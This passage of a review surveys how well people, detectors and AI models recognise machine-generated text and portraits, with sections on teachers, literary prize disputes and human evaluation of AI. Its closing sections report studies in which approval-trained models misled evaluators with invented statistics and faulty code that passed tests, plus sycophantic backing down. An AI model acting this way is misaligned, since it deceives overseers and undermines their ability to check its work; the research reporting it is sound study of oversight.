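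The machine's passages may have been unusually easy to learn from. The researchers used a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, which tends to produce repetitive text. In one example, sentence after sentence begins with the Czech for "I love". A reader who noticed the repetition after a few rounds of feedback would do well on the remaining pairs but might not get much better at recognizing ordinary AI text.

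### Pooling several people's answers

Voting helped Russell and colleagues' five expert readers, but it can make a group less accurate when its members are wrong more often than right. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right 73% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 27% of the time, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the members share.

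Majority voting can fail to improve accuracy even when the average judge beats chance. Suppose everyone classifies the same 60 pictures out of 100 correctly and gets the other 40 wrong. Each judge is 60% accurate, and so is the majority, however many people vote. StyleGAN faces pose this problem because many viewers make the same mistake of treating a typical face as a sign of a real person.

Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, found that averaging people's judgements of StyleGAN2 faces failed. Giving more weight to the most accurate judges helped somewhat, but correcting each judge's habitual errors worked better. The researchers used 32 faces of known origin to identify these errors, then adjusted each judge's other answers before averaging them. If someone usually calls generated faces real, for instance, that person's "real"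 counts as evidence that a face is generated. The method requires faces of known origin, and the correction could become wrong when a new generator makes different faces.

Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, had more success with simple pooling. Accuracy rose with group size, but combining two answers from the same person barely helped, presumably because people repeat their own mistakes. A majority vote worked best for small groups, while a method called "surprisingly popular" did better for larger ones. In this method, each participant also estimates how many others will agree, and the answer chosen is the one that is more common than people expected. This can produce the right answer even when only a minority knows it. For example, if 40% answer "AI" when participants expected only 25% to, the method chooses "AI", even though most people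 answered "real".

Weighting votes by confidence works only if people are more confident when they are right. Dolan reports that this was true of the super-recognisers in Dunn and colleagues' study but not of the other volunteers. That may be one reason to test a panel on items of known origin before trusting its more confident members.

### Software that judges text

The best software now recognises AI text far more reliably than most people do. Desai and colleagues compared general-purpose language models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram's maker, Pangram Labs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI and Pangram flagged none.

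Pangram made no errors on 9,687 texts, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03%, or three in 10,000. That estimate applies only to similar texts, because the researchers left out every text in another language and some web pages whose human authorship they doubted. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had classed as human. Nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes, because some of the articles may have been AI-written.

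Texts with mixed origins are harder to classify. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas, such as its claims and structure, from its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or revised the prose, six leading models correctly identified the prose as AI-made only 77% to 81% of the time. Part of this shortfall arises because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose. The lightest edits in one collection had changed a median of only 2% of the words, and such texts could reasonably be called human-written. The researchers did not score Pangram on these cases because it calls a text AI-assisted only after more substantial editing.

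Models differ more in the reverse case, in which a person writes up a model's ideas in their own words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made 98% of the time, but the other five models did so only 30% to 80% of the time. A model that is good at identifying who wrote a text may therefore still fail to identify whose ideas it contains.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, who declared no conflicts of interest, also found Pangram the most accurate of four detectors. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four language models write counterparts. The highest error rates for any kind of text were these:

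| Detector | Highest false-alarm rate | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.8% | 2% |
| OriginalityAI | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7% |
| RoBERTa, a free model trained on GPT-2's output | 78% | 51% |

These rates somewhat overstate how well all four detectors would do in ordinary use. A detector gives each text a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as "AI". Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each detector on each kind of text, then tested the detectors on the same passages they had used to choose it. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Someone with an unfamiliar kind of text would not know which threshold to use, although the researchers found that Pangram's results remained good at other thresholds.

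Which detector is best can depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Per text, the expected cost is

p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where *p* is the share of texts that are AI-made. Consider 1,000 restaurant reviews by people and 1,000 by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At the rates Jabarian and Imas found, GPTZero would wrongly flag 10 human reviews and miss 70 AI ones. OriginalityAI would wrongly flag 22 and miss 45. OriginalityAI makes fewer mistakes in total, but GPTZero is the better choice for anyone who considers a false accusation more than about twice as bad as a miss. The test had only 100 human restaurant reviews, so the example shows the method better than it ranks the two products.

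The harm from a detector's errors is hard to quantify, so Jabarian and Imas suggest starting with a cap on false alarms. For example, a user might let the detector flag at most 0.5% of human texts, set the threshold to meet that cap, and then check how much AI text it still catches. Only Pangram met that cap and still detected AI text well. It also resisted StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable to it.

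Not all software does so well. The two tools that Kalashnikova and colleagues tested were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for people. This is a large advantage (a d' of about 2.3 instead of 0.5, assuming neither the tools nor the people favoured one answer), but the tools still misjudged about one text in eight. Even Pangram, a leading detector, caught only 3% of the passages by Chakrabarty and colleagues' models, which were fine-tuned to imitate a single author.

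### Vision models and portraits

In July 2026, AI models overtook young adults at recognising generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 models on 198 of the portraits from the large human experiment. The best of the 14 models tested in June did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

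Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made, so its accuracy was only 88.6%. Its sensitivity (d') was 3.4, compared with 2.3 for people in their twenties. With a neutral threshold, that sensitivity would give about 96% accuracy, so the model's bias toward answering "AI" lowered its accuracy by about seven points. Users could recover some of that by accepting an "AI" verdict only when the model is very confident, if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

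The newest models' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. Both were about nine points more confident when right than when wrong. Older models were often badly overconfident. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was 87.5% confident on average but 58.3% accurate. The researchers say in their title that models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but by this they mean response bias. People of all ages showed almost no such bias. People's confidence can't be compared directly with the models', because people rated theirs only once, at the end.

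A model's verdict on a single picture is less reliable than its average score suggests. Each model saw four labelled example portraits before the test. When the researchers repeated the test five times with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over those five rounds but scored 84.5% in one of them. Some models also change their answers even when the prompt stays the same.

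The portraits had been publicly available online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. They were also clean copies, whereas people often crop, resize and recompress pictures as they share them online. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, point out that a detector can give different results for different copies of the same image. Checking several copies, or finding the earliest one posted, is therefore safer than relying on the first copy received.

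### When people see a machine's verdict

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies of real and fake videos with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detection model of the time were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction did better than either people or the model alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. In Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who had training, AI advice or similar help averaged about 65% accuracy.

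Combining people's judgments with a detector's is harder to justify when the detector is much more accurate, for example when a person judges 60 of 100 items correctly, the detector judges 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 36 | 4 |

The person and the detector disagree about 42 items, and the detector is right about 36 of those and wrong about six. Someone who always accepts its verdict will score 90%. Someone who accepts it in a random half of the disagreements will score 75%, which is better than judging alone but much worse than always accepting the verdict. To beat 90%, the person must reject more wrong verdicts than right ones. Even someone who rejected all six wrong verdicts would have to reject no more than five of the 36 right ones.

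When a person and a detector are equally accurate, as in the studies by Groh, Epstein and colleagues, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. A person who can tell even slightly better than chance which verdict is wrong can then be more accurate than either alone. This may no longer apply to text or portraits, where the best software is much more accurate than the average person.

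The way software presents its advice also affects how much it helps. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested more than 1,560 people and found that a plain verdict helped them more than a map of the parts of the face the model had relied on. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a related experiment on checking facts rather than judging origin. Human raters checked statements about which an AI assistant was less confident. The assistant was less accurate than the raters on these statements, but its help still made them more accurate overall. They relied on it too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, and were better at judging its help when they saw only the search results and other evidence it had found.

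A rater can check a search result, but an explanation of why a portrait looks generated may only restate the verdict. The vision models in the portrait study gave a reason for every answer. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual when they described a generated portrait as too smooth, but 78 points lower than usual when they described a real photograph that way. They evidently tended to call a picture too smooth whenever they had decided it was AI-made, whether or not they were right. None of the 19 models' explanations expressed doubt or mentioned a hunch, whereas about half of the human participants said they had relied on intuition.

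A user who can't see the difference between real and generated portraits therefore has little chance of telling a good explanation from a bad one. That user can still contribute evidence the model doesn't have, such as the original photograph.

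## What does this mean for teachers, examiners and reviewers?

Markers at the University of Reading in England missed nearly all the AI-written exam scripts that researchers mixed in with their students' work (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). Starting in the summer of 2023, the researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts by GPT-4 in five psychology modules, about 5% of the total. Markers raised concerns about four of them and mentioned AI for only two of those. The other 94% went unnoticed and, on average, earned about five percentage points more than the real students' scripts.

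The researchers submitted GPT-4's answers unedited. The markers also had guidance on what to look for, such as answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, material the module hadn't covered, and citations that didn't support the claims. But nobody asked them to judge where each script came from. Some may have had suspicions they thought too weak to report, so the 6% they flagged isn't comparable to a hit rate from a laboratory test. The researchers also couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate, because the real students took the exams at home and some probably used AI too.

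In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether teachers could tell ChatGPT's essays from pupils'. Each teacher judged four short English essays, two by German or Swiss pupils and two by ChatGPT, with one weak and one strong essay from each source.

| | 89 trainee teachers | 200 experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays called AI | 45% | 38% |
| Pupils' essays called AI | 46% | 27% |
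| Average accuracy | 49% | 55% |
| Average confidence | 77% | 80% |

The trainees could not tell AI essays from human ones, and the experienced teachers could do so only slightly (a d' of about 0.3). Both groups rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%, and were overconfident by about 25 to 28 percentage points. They were around nine points less confident when they answered "AI", perhaps because they knew it amounted to an accusation.

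The experienced teachers recognised the strong ChatGPT essay 64.5% of the time but the weak one only 11%. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a weak essay, and most teachers apparently didn't expect a machine to write one. But everyone saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so other essays could have given quite different results.

### Recent studies of assessors

Newer studies, including two in Ramos's review, mostly give similar results. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on extracts resembling German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, a d' of about 0.5, which is no better than the ordinary readers did in TURING. Šindlerová and colleagues (2026) had 60 trainee teachers judge essays in the style of 17-year-olds, and the trainees were right 49.9% of the time.

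Even with full manuscripts of about 2,500 words, the 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons in Jain (2026) identified the authorship correctly 54% of the time. Teachers have done somewhat better in other experiments, but *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, from TESOL, an association of English language teachers, puts the best results at about 70%. Russell and colleagues' readers were so accurate because they regularly used language models for writing, and years of marking evidently don't provide that kind of experience.

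Medical school admissions readers also did poorly. In Vaccaro and colleagues' *Death of the personal statement* (2026), 17 readers scored 309 essays written by applicants or AI, and identified the source correctly 56% of the time. They scored the AI essays higher on average (5.02 compared with 4.67), but tended to assume that a high-scoring essay was by a person. Fleckenstein and colleagues' experienced teachers were instead more suspicious of strong essays, perhaps because teachers expect pupils to write badly, whereas admissions readers may expect bad writing from AI.

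*Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. Its two raters judged personal statements for a physical therapy programme and were 97% and 99% accurate. Luck can't explain these scores, because a rater who scored 99% with at least one mistake must have judged at least 67 statements. The type of document can't explain them either, since Vaccaro and colleagues' readers also judged personal statements. The raters' close agreement (a kappa of 0.92) adds little information, because two people that accurate must agree at least 96% of the time.

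The number of statements each person read may matter. A model given similar instructions many times tends to repeat structures and phrases, and someone who reads dozens of its responses together can notice the pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' readers scored only about 19 essays each. The two raters may also have been unusually skilled, like the expert readers whom Russell and colleagues selected, or the AI statements may have been unusually crude. Testing the same raters on a few statements at a time, from several models and prompts, would help separate these explanations. Until then, a department shouldn't assume its own staff could match them.

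### How often is an accusation right?

Even a judge who beats chance can be wrong about most of the people they accuse. The share of accusations that are right depends on the base rate (*p*), the hit rate (*H*) and the false-alarm rate (*F*):

share of accusations that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, and the lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's study judge them all. They will flag 57% of the 20 AI essays, or about 11, and miss the other nine. They will also flag 36% of the 80 human essays, or about 29. Only about 11 of the 40 flagged essays will be AI-made, so a lecturer's suspicion raises the probability that AI wrote an essay from 20% to only about 28%.

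The next table shows how that figure changes with the base rate, and what would happen if the lecturers made fewer false accusations but still caught 57% of the AI essays.

| Share of essays that are AI-made | Accusations right at a 36% false-alarm rate | At a 5% false-alarm rate | At a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 38% | 75% |
| 20% | 28% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 61% | 92% | 98% |
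| 80% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |

When AI essays are common, even a poor judge's accusations are mostly right. But a teacher with a 36% false-alarm rate still accuses more than a third of the students who did their own work, however many others used AI. It is also hard to know how common AI essays are, because a teacher has to recognise them to count them.

Lecturers can't reach the right-hand columns just by being more cautious about accusing students, because they would also catch fewer AI essays. Under the standard signal detection model, someone with the lecturers' sensitivity who limited false alarms to 1% of human-written essays would catch only about 4% of AI essays. Among 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-made, that would mean about seven correct accusations and eight false ones. Reading's markers may also have had little ability to tell the scripts apart and good reason to report only strong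 suspicions. Catching 57% of AI essays with a 1% false-alarm rate would take a sensitivity (d') of about 2.5, which some expert readers and detectors achieve.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. If each honestly written essay has a 1% chance of leading to a false accusation, a student who writes 20 has an 18% chance of at least one. At 0.03% per essay, the chance is 0.6%. These figures assume that the mistakes are unrelated. In practice, a student whose natural style resembles a model's may face suspicion repeatedly, while most other students never do.

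### Who is wrongly accused?

Students who write well in a foreign language seem particularly likely to have their work mistaken for AI writing by human markers. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' study, where everyone was writing in English as a foreign language, experienced teachers wrongly called 37% of the pupils' strong essays AI-made, compared with 17% of their weak ones. TESOL also reports that teachers tend to take errors as a sign of a student's own work, and objects that this treats student writers as inherently flawed. This habit makes students who have worked hard to remove their errors more likely to be suspected.

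The evidence on detection software is disputed. Scarfe and colleagues cite research in which detectors classified non-native writers' English as AI more often than native writers'. Kejera (2026) makes the same criticism of detectors in general in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*. But the newest detectors make far fewer mistakes than early ones did, and Pangram did not label any human writing as AI in Desai and colleagues' test.

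That result makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule one out. The average error rate over thousands of texts can be low even if the rate for a small group is higher. If 200 of the texts (an invented figure) were by non-native writers, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% for that group, 50 times the upper limit for the whole collection. A convincing test would report separate rates for large groups of writers, including people who use translation or grammar software, which can make a text's style partly machine-made.

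### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In a 2026 dispute over a literary prize, the competing evidence was AI detector results and a writer's drafts. In May, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove", which the magazine Granta published. The writer Nabeel Qureshi then posted that the story seemed to be by ChatGPT, citing its sentence patterns. *AI is writing prize winning fiction*, an account by the detector company Pangram, reports that someone else ran the story through Pangram's detector, which classified it as entirely AI-generated.

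Granta asked another AI system, Claude, about the story. Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, reported Claude's conclusion that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though Claude also pointed to passages with odd, specific details that models rarely produce. Rausing warned that the verdict might reflect bias in the AI and that the truth might never be known.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month and cleared all five regional winners. It interviewed them about how they had worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). It did not use detectors because it had concerns about ownership and consent for unpublished work, and because it considered detector results inconclusive on their own. Nazir then won the overall prize. He described writing six or seven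 drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before moving on (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

The Foundation had evidence from drafts and interviews about how the author produced the story, whereas Pangram and Claude assessed only the finished story. The Foundation's statement describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check how strong it was.

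Some evidence suggests that Pangram rarely flags stories of this kind by mistake. It had also checked the prize's earlier winners, and Scroll.in reports that Jenna Russell, a Pangram researcher who led the study of expert readers, said none from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. With five winners a year since 2012, that would be about 65 stories. But even with no false alarms in 65 stories, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.5%, so this check can't settle whether any one flagged story was AI-written.

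Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was not naive to ask Claude but "just a few months early", since the latest models match specialised detectors. That supports using newer models in future, but it doesn't show that Claude's verdict on this story was right. How such cases come to light also matters, because if readers run thousands of stories through a detector, even a very low false-alarm rate will produce a few mistakes, and those stories will attract attention while the correctly cleared ones do not.

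A similar case followed in October, when Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had classified nearly all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", which had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. The organisers hired a digital forensic investigator to examine the Zimbabwean author's drafts. These were four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. The review also included interviews, found no evidence of AI use and upheld the award. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the accusations prompted some to ask whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors. Two cases can't answer that, but the people who choose which stories to test can introduce bias even if the software has none.

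### What assessors can do

If students can't reach an AI system during a supervised test, examiners don't have to guess who wrote the answers. Scarfe and colleagues report that many institutions have moved exams back into supervised rooms, but they note that take-home exams depend less on memory and suit students whose health or responsibilities make it hard to come to campus. A supervised exam also can't replace a dissertation, because it measures what someone can do in a few hours without the sources and revision that research requires.

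For longer work, an assessor can question the author. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding oral examinations to written assignments to check whether students understand what they hand in, but they did not test how well this works. Oral examinations are better at measuring understanding, which is what matters most for many courses, than at proving authorship, because a student who has studied an AI-written essay may answer every question and an honest student may freeze, especially in a second language. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours.

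Drafts and version history are more direct evidence of authorship, and both literary prizes relied on them. They can show how a text developed over weeks, including false starts and corrections that the author can then explain. But a cheat can ask a chatbot for earlier drafts or type out its answer slowly, and an honest writer may have deleted old files or worked on paper. Teachers can make it less likely that honest students lack drafts by asking them at the start to keep them. If nobody asked, missing drafts should count for little as evidence of cheating.

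Another option is to permit some AI use and require students to disclose it. The literature scholar Matthis Kepser defends AI assistance in the University of Bremen's *When AI Takes over Authorship, a Line Has Been Crossed*. He compares a chatbot to a virtual teacher and says it can make opportunities more equal, since not everyone has parents or lecturers who can help. The Caine Prize will also require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers in 2027. But people who break the rules can also lie on the form, and honest people may hesitate to disclose AI use because readers tend to mark down work they believe is AI-made. A disclosure rule needs to state which uses are acceptable, and assessors need to avoid penalising those uses.

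Admissions offices could also stop rewarding polished writing. Ramos argues that a personal statement should count only for verifiable facts about what an applicant has done, since wealthier applicants could already pay for professional editing. It would then matter less whether AI wrote the statement. But AI can invent experiences as easily as it can improve sentences, so someone would still have to check the facts. A statement reduced to facts might also add little to a standard application form.

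Detectors can help decide which work deserves a closer look. The best are much more accurate than most assessors. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, and $376 with Pangram, a dedicated detector. But even a correct result may not establish misconduct, because it doesn't show whether the student had permission to use AI or only had help with phrasing. A student also can't challenge a percentage the way they can challenge a witness's account or a claim that a source is missing. GPTZero, which sells a detector, advised against using its results to punish students, as Scarfe and colleagues noted in 2024.

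A model that can identify AI text may also identify the human author, which is a further problem for peer reviewers. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. An editor who asks a model whether an anonymous review is AI-written could therefore learn who wrote it. Most students face less risk, because models rarely recognise people who have published little online.

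A flag from a good detector is enough reason to ask for drafts and talk to the author. A marker's unaided hunch is much weaker evidence, and a marker who acts on one should start with questions about the work rather than an accusation. If the drafts and the conversation support the author, the assessor should normally accept that, as happened with both prizes, unless there is other evidence, such as invented sources. Invented sources are a fault whoever wrote the text, and they are often easier to prove than AI authorship.

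## What does this mean for people who evaluate AI systems?

People who evaluate AI systems usually know that a machine produced the answer, so they seldom need to detect machine-generated content. They do need to know whether the answer is right. Many people worry that if we are bad at detecting machine-generated content, we may also be bad at evaluating it. That would matter because developers depend on human judgement in several places.

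Developers use people's judgments to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose between two of them. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the best way to understand how this changes a model is to look at the style of its answers.

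Developers also ask experts to compare a model's work with a person's. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations judge unlabelled reports, slides and spreadsheets, some made by other professionals in their field and some by AI models. People also check single answers, such as factual claims, before anyone relies on them.

### From poor detection to poor oversight

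The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. People often can't tell an AI system's output from a person's work.
2. Someone who can't tell whether an AI system produced an answer can't tell whether the answer is wrong.
3. Developers rely on people to notice wrong answers.
4. Human oversight of AI systems is therefore unreliable.

Most readers without much experience of language models can't reliably tell machine-generated text from human writing, though Russell and colleagues' experts can. Developers rely on people to notice errors in AI output, along with automatic tests and other models, but people can find errors without knowing the source, and knowing the source doesn't show them where the errors are. For example, anyone can check that 17 × 24 is 408, though nobody could tell from the number whether a person or a machine worked it out.

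Still, both judgements can fail because people treat style as evidence. Jakesch and colleagues' participants took warm, informal wording as a sign of a human author. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, long or flattering. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a language model imitated people who had spoken on the BBC programme *Question Time*, and participants rated the imitations as more authentic than what the speakers had really said. The imitations' advantage in authenticity was large when participants saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both, but their advantage in coherence stayed large.

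Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them, according to research by Sharma and colleagues reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering.

So the argument fails as it stands, but its conclusion could still be true. To find out, researchers have to test whether people notice wrong answers.

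### What training on approval did

Wen and colleagues ran such a test on models that are now several generations old. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by arguing for one of two possible answers, and another to write short programs. They then trained both further with rewards that imitated human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers from before and after this further training, with three minutes for each, and ten students did the same for programs, with ten minutes for each.

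| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval rose after training, but the models barely became more accurate. The figures for wrong outputs cover only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. In one condition, evaluators who were given a model's argument were wrong 58.5% of the time about which of two answers was correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

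After training, the question-answering model produced more convincing made-up statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

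For the programs, the reward came from two simple tests rather than from human ratings. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, and because it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another. Current models are far more capable, and their developers may use better rewards, so these percentages are weak evidence about any model in use today. The experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging answers even when they know a machine wrote them.

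One proposed remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) trained models on feedback given after a simulation of the results of their advice, such as advice to a shopper. These models outperformed models trained on immediate feedback, even on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on. This method works only where someone can simulate the consequences or wait for them.

### More time and more help

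Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time, but more time doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also given them a list of points to check. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the main study.

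Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have found support for some of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. This happened even among the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

In a separate study by the same team, 192 people each questioned an older model about four problems. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong.

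Some participants overcame a wrong answer by getting the model to contradict itself. This method is flawed because many models back down when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider can't tell a model that has found its mistake from one that is merely deferring. If a model would also have abandoned a correct answer, its backing down is poor evidence that it was wrong.

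Google DeepMind had better results by using human judgments only where an AI rater had low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, individual human raters judged the accuracy of AI-written sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater. The AI rater had low confidence on 280 of the 1,918 sentences and was right about only 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of the human raters was right about 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the human raters search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

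People helped here because they judged only the cases in which they were better than the machine. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to judge everything, including many questions on which they would have done best to defer. But people who see only the doubtful cases can't catch the mistakes the AI rater makes confidently. By these figures, those were about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes.

In a later round, raters with more practice averaged 82.7% accuracy on their own. Search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team that tests an assistant only once could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

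### Comparisons that are only partly blind

When experts compare a model's work with a person's, the organisers hide the source so that opinions about AI don't affect the verdict. If the experts recognise the source anyway, the comparison is not blind.

Wang and colleagues examined how recognising a text's source relates to preferring it. Ten of their annotators saw unlabelled texts from six collections in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. For each item, they chose a human text, a machine text, a second machine text from a prompt designed to make it sound more human, or none of these. They preferred the human text about half the time. They generally chose it where detection was easy, as with Chinese essays, but chose machine text at least two thirds of the time where detection was harder, as with Russian and Arabic summaries. Questions that called for sympathy were an exception, as three of four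 annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were unkind.

The researchers conclude that people favour human authors when they recognise them and machine text when they are unsure, but the second claim is doubtful. Two of the three texts came from machines, so random choice would pick a machine text two thirds of the time. If the reported figure combines both machine versions, as it seems to, the annotators may have had no preference where detection was hard. Overall, they chose the human text half the time, which shows a preference for it, since random choice would give a third.

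Quality could also explain the link. If a machine's essays are shallow, readers will easily recognise them and also dislike them, and the annotators did describe the human essays as more coherent and sincere. The Russian news articles provide better evidence because the annotators all judged the same material, though there were only three of them. The one who had identified every source correctly preferred the human texts, while the two less accurate annotators preferred the machine's.

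Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers removed models' names from the files but kept the style, because changing it would have changed the work. Experts rated 47.6% of the files from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the human's. Because that figure is close to half, even a modest bias could matter. Suppose graders choose a model's work 50% of the time when they can't tell the source, but only 40% of the time when they can. If they recognise the model in 40% of pairs, it would score 46%.

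Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Layout is part of professional work, so it was reasonable for graders to reward it. But evaluators can't tell from a single preference score how much of a model's success came from appearance.

Organisers can randomly attach true and false labels to the same work, as Sears and Weisberg did with short stories, and measure how much the labels change the ratings. This is a better check than asking graders afterwards to guess the source of each item, because people tend to attribute work they like to humans, which makes their guesses hard to interpret. A labelled comparison can also be the right choice if the aim is to learn how customers will react to work they know is AI-made.

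### When the "human" data come from a machine

Evaluators also need to detect AI use when they pay people for ratings, reference answers or survey responses, because some of those people use language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used one when nobody mentioned language models. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for instance by blocking copy and paste, reduced use by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

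More recent evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may not have been using a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44% of whom said they had seen language-model use in their crowdsourced data. Distinctive style was one of the most common ways they spotted it. Relying on human judgement in this way risks missing AI text and rejecting honest workers who write well.

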